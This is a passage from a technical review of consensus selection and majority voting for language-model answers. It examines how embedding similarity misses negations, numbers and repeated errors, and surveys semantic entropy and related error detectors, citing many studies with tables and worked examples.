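Frias also examined a working program that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction had kept its meaning. The program flagged a rewrite only when the cosine fell below .60, so it missed all 56 harmful changes, which had cosines between .83 and nearly 1. One of these, with a cosine of .96, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. The scores were least useful for detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened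 to "should". On a separately written test set, texts with changed quantities nearly always scored higher than faithful rewrites.

Adjusting the cutoff didn't solve the problem, because the best cutoff depended on how much wording the texts shared, which can't be determined from the cosine alone. Frias also fitted a rule that accounted for word overlap, using the 20 original sentences and their variants, and then tested it on two sets of rewritten instructions. It reached 75 percent balanced accuracy on one set but only 53 percent, close to chance, on the other, which was written separately.

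Cao had more success by changing how the cosine is calculated, giving more weight to the positions in the vectors that best separated paraphrases from negated sentences. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on a three-option test rose from 59 to 74 percent. The encoders were unchanged, so their vectors already contained information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity was not using well.

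### Which changes encoders miss

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) compared different types of edit. Their program turns a sentence into a graph showing who does what to whom, changes the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. For example, swapping two roles turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". They kept only edits that an entailment model confidently classified as contradicting the original, and two people who checked 200 of them agreed that nearly all had changed the meaning.

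The test covered 29 encoders and more than 13,000 sentences. An encoder failed if it placed an edited version of a sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase.

| Edit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Adding a negation | 29.2% |
| Swapping two roles | 20.8% |
| Removing a detail | 10.3% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.7% |

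These failure rates are far below the 99.58 percent in *Focus On Facts*. These texts are single sentences, so one edit changes more of the meaning, and the paraphrases are not several times as long as the originals. The entailment filter also removed subtler edits. The failure rate may well be higher in longer texts, such as summaries or biographies.

On a combined score where 1 is perfect, sentence-t5-large reached .87 and the weakest encoder about .50. General rankings were only a moderate guide, since the top encoder on a popular benchmark came 19th of 29 here. Differences were larger on a set of paraphrases that shared fewer words with their originals. The best encoder scored .95 on paraphrases with similar wording but .80 on the more varied ones, which are closer to what a language model produces when it answers freely.

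None of these edits targeted numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 encoders on questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company. The two answers were identical except that one gave a stake of 20 percent and the other 5 percent. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question only 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly 50 percent. The test contained no dates, but this result suggests that encoders may also have trouble with them.

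This test requires more than consensus selection does. To pass it, an encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas an agreement score only needs texts with different numbers to be farther apart than texts with the same number. In a more relevant experiment, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000. The cosine similarity between sentences with neighbouring numbers was close to 1, much higher than between the numbers embedded alone, because the rest of the sentence left the number with little influence on the embedding.

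The embedding may still contain the number. Deng and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the number from the embedding and reported the fit as adjusted R². Their values are all above 1, which happens only when a vector has more entries than there are test texts. A higher adjusted value then means a worse fit, so their conclusion that the smaller encoders did best is backwards. Undoing the adjustment for 300 test texts gives an ordinary R² of roughly .8 to .9 for five of the largest encoders, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Some of this fit may come from the subject of the sentence, because prices and percentages tend to differ in size. But the result is consistent with the evidence from negation that a vector can contain a detail that hardly affects the cosine.

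Names can have a much larger effect. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, replaced only the names of people and countries in film and book plots. Average similarity between versions of the same plot ranged from .68 to .89, depending on the encoder. They regard this sensitivity to names as a bias, since the story is the same. In a factual text, though, a different name usually means a different claim, so some sensitivity is useful.

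Sensitivity to names can hide other errors. In one of Manchanda and Shivaswamy's examples, the first story has Alejandro feeding an injured bird, the second describes Jelani doing the same in different words, and the third has Alejandro eating the bird. For 13 of 14 encoders, the first story was closer to the third than to the second. Consensus selection could therefore favour a biography with the right name and the wrong events. Manchanda and Shivaswamy also changed every name in a plot at once, and a single wrong name in a long text may have little effect.

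### False answers and source documents

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether similarity can identify answers that aren't supported by a source document. The main score combined three measures: how far the answer's embedding is from the nearest document's, whether the document entails the answer, and how many of the answer's words have no close match in the document. Sinha also tested embeddings on their own. A program flagged answers that scored above a threshold, which Sinha set to catch about 95 percent of false answers. Coverage is the share of false answers flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful answers flagged.

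For one dataset, Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, and the program caught 95.8 percent of them with no false alarms. On HaluEval, a set of false answers written by ChatGPT, catching about 95 percent meant also flagging every correct answer, both with the combined score and with embeddings alone. A larger OpenAI encoder did no better.

GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge whether each answer was faithful to its document, caught 67 percent of the false answers and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the faithful ones. Comparing that false-alarm rate with one measured at 95 percent coverage isn't quite fair, so Sinha estimates the rate for embeddings at 67 percent coverage, which is about 78 percent. That is worse than flagging 67 percent of answers at random, which would on average flag 67 percent of the faithful ones.

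The samples were small. Sinha tested the judging model on 200 examples and gives its false-alarm rate as 7 percent in the main results but 11 percent in an appendix. The 50 percent false-alarm rate reported for a set of 238 biographies is based on only about 19 faithful texts, because 92 percent of the biographies contained errors. The large difference on HaluEval is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain.

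More importantly for consensus selection, Sinha compared answers with documents, not with one another. A false answer can be as close to a document as the true answer and still be far from the true answer. Marín's results suggest this happens in HaluEval. In a sample of 500 pairs, the average cosine between the correct and the false answer ranged from .10 to .78 across four encoders. Marín also found that similarity between question and answer separated true from false answers well on this dataset. This is compatible with Sinha's result, which concerns similarity between answers and documents.

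Correct and false answers were harder to separate on Marín's own set of 212 questions. False answers that a non-expert wrote from memory had average cosines of .72 to .92 with the correct ones, and false answers that a language model wrote on request had .86 to .96. The correct answer was more similar to the question than the non-expert's false answer was in 69 to 78 percent of cases. This comparison worked better when the false answer used vocabulary from a neighbouring subject, and barely beat chance when the false answer kept a standard technical format and changed only the content.

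### Two near-copies against three correct answers

Similar cosines don't always lead to a wrong choice, because consensus selection also depends on how similar the correct samples are to one another. Suppose a model produces five answers. Three are correct but worded differently, and each has a cosine of .83 with every other answer. The other two make the same mistake in nearly the same words, so their cosine with each other is .99. Both figures come from averages in *Focus On Facts*, but the example is invented.

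| | c1 | c2 | c3 | w1 | w2 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (correct) | 1 | .83 | .83 | .83 | .83 | .83 |
| c2 (correct) | .83 | 1 | .83 | .83 | .83 | .83 |
| c3 (correct) | .83 | .83 | 1 | .83 | .83 | .83 |
| w1 (wrong) | .83 | .83 | .83 | 1 | .99 | .87 |
| w2 (wrong) | .83 | .83 | .83 | .99 | 1 | .87 |

Each wrong answer scores (.99 + 3 × .83)/4 = .87, and each correct one scores .83, so consensus selection returns a wrong answer even though most samples are correct. A person who counted how many answers made each claim would choose correctly.

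More generally, suppose there are k correct samples with an average cosine of a among themselves, and m wrong samples with an average cosine of b. If the average cosine between the two groups is c, the wrong group has the higher average score when

(m − 1)(b − c) > (k − 1)(a − c)

In the example, a and c are equal, so the right side is zero, and adding more correct samples of the same kind wouldn't help. Even with 98 correct samples and 2 wrong ones, the wrong ones would win by about .002. The correct group wins the original example if its members have an average cosine above .91 with one another. For that, the encoder must give the three answers very similar embeddings because they make the same claim, despite their different wording.

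Clustering might not fix the problem. The two wrong answers form the only obvious cluster, since the correct answers are no closer to one another than to the wrong ones.

A correct answer can also share its wording with the wrong ones. If c1 were nearly identical to w1 and w2 except for the mistaken fact, all three would score .91, and tiny differences between their vectors would decide which one the method returned. The method would then be selecting for the shared wording, and whether it returned the correct fact would be almost a matter of chance.

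Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models about recurring events in 2020 and 2022 in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*. They drew 150 answers to each of 200 prompts from every model, labelled them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured the distances between their embeddings. Correct answers were usually closer to one another than wrong answers were, the reverse of the pattern in the example. When that holds, the similarity among correct answers makes one of them more likely to be chosen.

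The groups overlapped heavily, however. The average distance between a correct and a wrong answer was only 1.13 times the average distance between answers in the same group. Ricco and colleagues could separate the groups much better along one direction in the vector space, but finding it required answers already labelled correct or wrong, and a user of consensus selection doesn't have those labels. The labels were also imperfect, matching human judgments in 88 percent of 1,000 checked cases.

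Ricco and colleagues studied only prompts to which a model gave several correct answers, so their finding that wrong answers are more scattered than correct ones doesn't cover questions on which a model makes the same mistake almost every time.

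## Studies that measure agreement and truth separately

On some questions, a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample. Consensus selection would then choose a false text even with a perfect encoder. To measure how often this happens, researchers grade each response separately for agreement and for truth.

### Embeddings trained to recognise the same answer

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* reports separate grades for agreement and truth for a consensus selection method that needs no separate encoder. After the language model finishes a response, a program appends six summary tokens and has the model process them. The program averages the model's internal vectors for these tokens, scales the result to length 1 and uses it as the response's embedding. The model's intermediate results for the response are still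 in memory, so this step adds at most 0.9 percent to the running time. Universal Self-Consistency, in which the model rereads all the samples, added 7 to 18 percent.

Training adjusts only the summary tokens, about three millionths of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. The training data are responses to mathematics, trivia and exam questions, each labeled by the answer it reached. Training reduces the contrastive loss from the previous section, but the positives are responses with the same answer instead of paraphrases, and the negatives are responses with different answers. Two long solutions that end in the same number should therefore get similar vectors even if their wording differs. But the labels don't depend on whether the answer is correct, so training also pulls together responses that share a wrong answer.

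To choose among 10 samples, the program averages exponentials of the cosines instead of the cosines themselves:

score(i) = the sum of exp(cos(i, j)/0.5) over all j other than i, divided by N − 1

An identical response adds 7.4 to the sum and one whose embedding is at right angles adds 1, so similar responses count for much more. This is the kernel from Kobayashi's proof, the von Mises-Fisher kernel, with κ set to 2. It is narrower than the kernel he used for headlines, but not very narrow. In the earlier example of six embeddings on a circle, it would still pick the sample at 20 degrees, between the two groups.

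An optional step, Dynamic Top-K, compares each response only with its nearest neighbours. Suppose 4 of 10 responses have cosines of .95 with one another and every other pair has a cosine of .30. The highest average cosine is .95 over three neighbours but falls to .79 over four. That is the largest drop, so the program uses three neighbours and picks a response from the group of four.

### More agreement, little more truth

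The table gives results without the optional step. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers avoid common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 identified the most common conclusion and judged whether each response was true.

| Model and benchmark | Random response is in the majority | Chosen response is in the majority | One response is correct | Chosen response is correct |
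|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH | 64.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | 74.9% | 91.9% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| Llama 8B, TruthfulQA | 73.7% | 93.0% | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen 8B, MATH | 84.5% | 97.4% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| Qwen 8B, TriviaQA | 67.1% | 93.5% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 8B, TruthfulQA | 73.7% | 94.0% | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Llama 70B, MATH | 83.7% | 99.2% | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Llama 70B, TriviaQA | 91.7% | 99.2% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
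| Llama 70B, TruthfulQA | 77.4% | 94.1% | 48.0% | 48.8% |

The method is very good at finding a majority response, but this hardly improves truthfulness on TruthfulQA. With Llama 70B, it chose a majority response 94.1 percent of the time. The chosen response was true 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 48.0 percent for a single response. The study used at most 1,000 questions per benchmark, so this gain amounts to no more than about eight answers. The gain with Llama 8B was larger, at 3.6 points.

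Dividing the gain in accuracy by the gain in agreement makes the benchmarks easier to compare. With Llama 8B, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on TriviaQA, 4.4 on MATH and 1.9 on TruthfulQA for every 10-point rise in agreement. With Llama 70B, the figures were 1.5, 2.3 and 0.5. TruthfulQA had the lowest ratio for all three models.

Code generation gave a similar result for one model. On HumanEval, selection raised Llama 70B's rate of majority responses from 76.8 to 93.3 percent, but 82.3 percent of its programs passed the tests with or without selection. The pass rate rose from 54.5 to 57.9 percent for Llama 8B and from 77.8 to 79.3 percent for Qwen 8B. On news summaries, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.8 points for Llama 8B, 0.6 for Qwen 8B and almost nothing for Llama 70B. On free-form answers to search queries, ROUGE-L rose by 1.3 points for Llama 8B and by less than 0.2 for the other two models.

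The method and majority voting scored within 0.3 points of each other for every model, averaged over six benchmarks with short answers. This is expected, since the method was designed to imitate a vote. Unlike exact voting, it also works on long responses.

The paper states that its method had the highest truth scores on TruthfulQA, but in its own results for Llama 70B, Universal Self-Consistency scored about two points higher. It reached 50.6 percent, although it picked a majority response only 86.5 percent of the time. The difference could be chance, but a language model that reads the candidates can choose a better one from the minority, which is not possible when selecting by agreement score.

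The researchers also replaced the summary tokens with an ordinary Sentence-BERT encoder, which makes the method nearly the same as plain consensus selection. With Llama 8B, 42.7 percent of the chosen responses on TruthfulQA were true, almost as many as with the trained tokens. On MATH, the ordinary encoder scored 43.9 percent, against 52.6 for the trained tokens. Training Sentence-BERT with the same loss raised its score to 50.4 percent on MATH but only to 43.1 on TruthfulQA. Better embeddings therefore closed most of the gap on MATH but helped very little on TruthfulQA, where the samples themselves must be the main limit.

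### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined this problem precisely in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They start with a model's answer from greedy decoding. If it is wrong, they draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and use an entailment model to compare the answers in pairs. Two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other. If all 16 are equivalent, the mistake is a self-consistent error, and otherwise it is an inconsistent one.

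The study counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. Consensus selection can't correct these errors, because every sample gives the same wrong answer.

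An error counts as consistent only if all 15 samples match, so the counts understate the problem. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95 percent of the time, all 15 samples will match only 46 percent of the time. In the other cases the error counts as inconsistent, but consensus selection would almost certainly still return it.

Tan and colleagues then tested programs that try to detect wrong answers. The table gives results for Llama 8B on SciQ as AUROC, the chance that a program rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, where guessing gives .50.

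| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | .82 | .63 |
| The model judges its own answer | .76 | .63 |
| Semantic entropy | .88 | .46 |
| Probe | .92 | .79 |
| Probe with a second model | .94 | .87 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples vary in meaning. Its collapse in performance on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition of those errors, since their samples don't vary in meaning. The other detectors' drops are more informative because the definition does not guarantee them.

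The probe is a small network that learns to predict errors from the model's internal vectors. For the version in the last row, a program feeds the question and the finished answer to a second language model and trains another probe on that model's vectors. If s₁ and s₂ are the two probes' error scores, the final score is

(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

with λ chosen on validation data. The motive was that different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen 14B made one, only 9.6 percent led Llama 70B to repeat the same mistake consistently.

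It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the second model being different and how much from it being better. When Qwen 72B checked answers from Qwen 7B, the best λ was 1.00, so the smaller model's own probe contributed nothing. But a second model with only 3 billion parameters also helped, raising AUROC from .825 to .836 with Qwen and to .845 with Llama. Both probes need training answers labelled as right or wrong, which users of consensus selection usually don't have.

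### Twenty-five votes on questions without a checker

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked whether more sampling makes answers more truthful when no program can check them. They tested five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, on the four benchmarks the paper describes, though its abstract mentions five. All the questions have two possible answers. Com2Sense asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense, BoolQ consists of factual yes-or-no questions, and Predict-the-Future asks about events after the models' training data ended. The fourth benchmark consists of 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

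They drew 25 samples per question and compared majority voting with four other rules. Two of the four used the models' stated confidence, and two used their predictions of how others would answer. No rule improved accuracy consistently. The table shows the majority-voting results at a temperature of 1, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Questions | One sample | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
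| Humanity's Last Exam, yes-or-no | 35 | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| BoolQ | 100 | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Predict-the-Future | 100 | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Com2Sense | 100 | 63.7% | 46.4% |

With 100 questions, one model's result is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so a gain of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The large fall on Com2Sense is probably not real. GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5 percent of the time, but its majority answers were right only 38.9 percent of the time. If both figures described the same responses, single answers would have to be right at least 39 percent of the time, on average, even on the questions that the vote got wrong. With votes that close, a new set of samples would change the majority answer on more than a tenth of all questions. But when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, only 1.5 percent of the majority answers on this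 benchmark changed, so the two accuracy figures probably come from different sets of responses.

Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, didn't help either, which the researchers attribute to correlated errors. In a separate test on MATH, the most common wrong answer made up 65 to 87 percent of a model's wrong responses on the problems where the vote failed. When several models got the same problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time.

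Shared knowledge can't fully explain such correlations. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to .35. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that comes from two models preferring the same letters, so the models must react to something in the strings in similar ways. This test can't show whether the same tendency causes mistakes about facts.

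The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is called *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The original abstract said that polling cannot make answers more truthful, but this version's lay summary says only that it usually fails to. The summary also suggests treating agreement as a possible warning sign that a question needs checking.

### Consistency in 26 models

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 open models each multiple-choice question 10 times. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of its answers matched. The table shows results for four models on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, at a temperature of 0.3. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, is the share of wrongly answered questions on which the model was consistent.

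| Model | Consistent | Right when consistent | Average accuracy | Errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 53% | 81% | 59% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 73% | 65% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 84% | 83% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 81% | 81% | 95% |

Consistency is a useful sign of correctness for the 8B base model, whose consistent answers were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for all its answers. It is almost useless for Llama 70B, which was consistent on nearly every question, including nearly every one it got wrong. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, seems to make consistency less informative, as larger size does.

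A higher temperature makes agreement rarer and, on this benchmark, more reliable. At a temperature of 1, the 8B base model was consistent on only 11 percent of questions but right on 94 percent of those. That might be acceptable to a user who can leave the other questions unanswered, but consensus selection always returns a text.

The pattern didn't hold on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. BioMistral-7B, a model tuned on medical text, was consistent on 34 percent of questions at a temperature of 0.7. It was right on only 20 percent of those, compared with 33 percent on average, so agreement was a sign of error. One possible cause is that the model tends to choose a particular letter when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

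The published MMLU-Redux results for IBM's 8-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter Granite models are identical at all three temperatures, although the two models' MedQA results differ widely. At least one set of the MMLU-Redux results is presumably a copying mistake. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the test questions may have been in the larger models' training data.

### GPT and Claude models

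Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that students on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The students took 50 samples per question in each run, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from .20 to .59.

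High agreement was a poor sign of correctness for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. On GPQA, it reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62 percent of cases, and 36 percent of those majority answers were wrong. The students didn't record which model versions they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's, but the two models were equally accurate.

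Part of the agreement did not depend on the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, and the model kept the same answer across all shuffles on only 35 percent of the questions. Free text has no answer options, so this problem may not affect consensus selection on essays or summaries, but multiple-choice studies can overstate how often a model's wrong answers are stable.

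In a smaller test with 10 samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of GPQA questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, was 20 percent. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both missed 14 of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Some shared errors may reflect mistakes in the answer key, and Ding notes that a few GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

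Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants of each kind, rather than resampling the same prompt. They then scored agreement among the answers from 0 to 1.

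Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60 percent had an agreement score of at least .8, and most of those were identical across all the variants. Agreement was still a useful signal, since only 5.8 percent of high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 34 percent of low-agreement ones. Most errors had high agreement because about 90 percent of all answers did. An accurate model's high-agreement answers can be expected to be wrong less often than its other answers but still account for most of its errors.

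The two models also shared many mistakes. If their errors were independent, both should have been wrong on about 45 of 4,264 items. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of those both were consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare 159 with 45 and report a ratio of 3.5, but 45 is the expected number of all shared errors, not only the consistent ones, so the fairer ratio is 282 to 45, or about 6. Not all of the excess shows a shared misconception, because errors would coincide anyway on questions that are hard for both models, and many of the items are variants of the same question.

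The same caution applies to *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage-processing agents that presents each problem twice with different documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to err on the second version if it had erred on the first, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation. But a model with no false beliefs would have a ratio of about 8 if it failed at random half the time on 10 percent of problems and 2 percent of the time on the rest. Checking whether the wrong answers are the same is necessary to tell a hard problem from a false belief.

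### When the commonest answer is right

Voting seems to help in some of these studies and to make no difference in others. It helps on a question if the right answer is the most common one and hurts if a wrong answer is most common, as the earlier example of easier and harder questions showed.

This explains most of what Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found. On their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, single samples were right 10 to 28 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so the most common answer was usually wrong and voting could only hurt. On Predict-the-Future, the models had no relevant knowledge to use. BoolQ was the only benchmark where voting had a fair chance of helping. Two models gained 2.2 and 5.9 points there, and three did not change.

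The researchers also say that voting works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong answers. That is true of methods that use a verifier, but majority voting does not use one. Wang and colleagues used majority voting to raise PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 points, and they used the answer key only to grade the result.

Majority voting helps with recall as well as reasoning. It raised Llama 8B from 62.4 to 72.7 percent on TriviaQA, which tests recall, a gain of 10.3 points compared with 13.1 on MATH. TruthfulQA differs because its questions attract a particular wrong answer. When a model has only partly learned an obscure name, its wrong answers vary across samples and don't outvote the right one, but a popular myth is the same in every sample and can win the vote.

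Llama 70B started at 85.2 percent on TriviaQA, so it had much less room to improve than Llama 8B did. That doesn't explain its result on TruthfulQA, where about half of its single responses were false. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* also sampled its ten candidates at a fairly high temperature of 0.9. If the single responses were sampled at the same temperature, some of the improvement only makes up for errors that random sampling introduced, and greedy decoding might have achieved part of it with one generation.

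*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* isolates the effect of reasoning by comparing Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the parameters the same. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers from the 8B model would match from .38 to .51, and this chance rose in all ten comparisons. More matching errors should make voting worse, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right, from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement for models with and without reasoning.

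Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, this happened with the two small models on GPQA Diamond, where average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen 7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama 8B. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many small losses. If one sample has a 10 percent chance of being right and the most common answer is wrong, voting can lower that chance by only 10 points, but if the chance is 40 percent and the right answer is the most common, voting can raise it by 60.

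A better selection rule could correct some of the majority vote's errors, but not all of them. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples in 43 percent of cases. In the other 57 percent, no rule for choosing among the samples could have succeeded.

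Ma and Zhang also tried to correct the vote by making eight further attempts and replacing the majority answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the same model simply reasoned again, the answer almost never changed. It worked better to have the model write programs and then run them. When at least six of the eight had to agree, programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and made no correct votes wrong.

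A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 per 100. But when it helped the weakest of the three models, the combination was less accurate than a simple vote among the second model's own eight answers. A user who has access to a better model is therefore probably better off using it alone than having it correct the weaker model's consensus.

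## Detecting errors from disagreement, overall and claim by claim

Consensus selection returns a text for every prompt, even when the samples have almost nothing in common. It picks a winner from ten answers whether their agreement scores fall between .94 and .96 or between .31 and .35, though in the second case the winner may be ahead only by chance. A user who looks at the scores as well as the ranking can treat low agreement as a warning, and then give no answer or check the answer against a source.

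The simplest measure of overall agreement is the average of all N agreement scores, which equals the average cosine over all pairs of samples. The threshold for low agreement depends on the encoder, because some encoders produce high cosines even for unrelated texts.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement by grouping answers by meaning. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different claim. For example, when asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 70B described a different function in each of three samples.

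Their program draws ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each follows from the other, as judged by an entailment model or a language model. If P(C) is the probability of group C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The standard version estimates P(C) from the probabilities the model gave to the answers. A discrete version instead uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the texts. It performs about as well.

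Suppose a program asks for Australia's capital ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete entropy is −(.7 ln .7 + .2 ln .2 + .1 ln .1) = .80. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10 = 2.30. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so ten answers of "Sydney" also give 0 and the user gets no warning.

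Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of .790 across six models and five sets of questions, compared with .698 for the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true and .691 for an entropy based on exact wordings. But grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. Llama 2 sometimes dated the launch of a British broadcaster's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

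Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with mistakes a model makes consistently. They argue that confabulations were still a main source of error in the models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. This may be less true of newer models, since most of the wrong answers that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave to financial questions had high agreement.

### Choosing a cutoff

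To turn a score into a decision, a user can choose an acceptable rate of false alarms. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, they calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts with an equal or higher score) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

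If 4 of 99 calibration prompts have an entropy at least as high as the new prompt's, p is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = .05. A program that flags every prompt with a p of .10 or less will flag about 10 percent of the prompts the model answers correctly.

At that false-alarm rate, semantic entropy caught 81 percent of the prompts that Llama 3.1-8B got wrong on TriviaQA, but only 51 percent on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Combining four scores raised these figures to 88 and 65 percent.

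The results are probably too optimistic for someone using consensus selection. The researchers counted a prompt as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 samples were right. A prompt with 15 right answers and 5 scattered wrong ones therefore counted as an error, although consensus selection would probably return a right answer. This definition makes any measure of scatter look better at detecting errors.

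### Uncertainty from embeddings

Semantic entropy needs a second model to compare the answers pair by pair. Ten answers require 45 comparisons, or 90 if the model tests each pair in both directions. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) replaces these comparisons with distances between embeddings. It adapts Kernel Language Entropy, an earlier method that uses an entailment model to rate how similar two answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups.

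1. Draw ten answers, convert them to lowercase, remove the punctuation and put the question in front of each.
2. Embed them with BGE, a general-purpose encoder.
3. Give each pair of answers the weight exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖²/(2σ²)), where eᵢ and eⱼ are their embeddings and σ is 0.1.
4. Put the weights in a matrix W, and let D be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Compute the matrix exponential K = exp(−t(D − W)) with t = 0.3. This "heat kernel" describes how heat would spread among the answers if it flowed more easily between similar ones.
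5. Rescale K so that its diagonal adds up to 1, find its eigenvalues λ, and compute −Σ λ log λ.

For vectors of length 1, the weight in step 3 equals exp(−100(1 − cosine)). A pair with a cosine of .99 gets a weight of .37, and a pair with a cosine of .95 gets less than .01. So only nearly identical answers count as similar, whereas consensus selection gives both pairs almost the same credit.

The next table compares the two entropies for ten answers when answers with the same meaning have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0.

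| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy | EGKE |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1.30 |
| 5 and 5 | .69 | 2.04 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | .80 | 1.94 |
| All different | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The minimum of 1.30 doesn't affect detection, which depends only on the order of the scores. But the two measures rank the middle rows in opposite orders. EGKE's order seems more useful to someone who will return the most common answer, since an even split leaves the choice to chance.

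Sankalpana and colleagues tested EGKE on 400 questions from each of five datasets. They used six 2023 models from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models.

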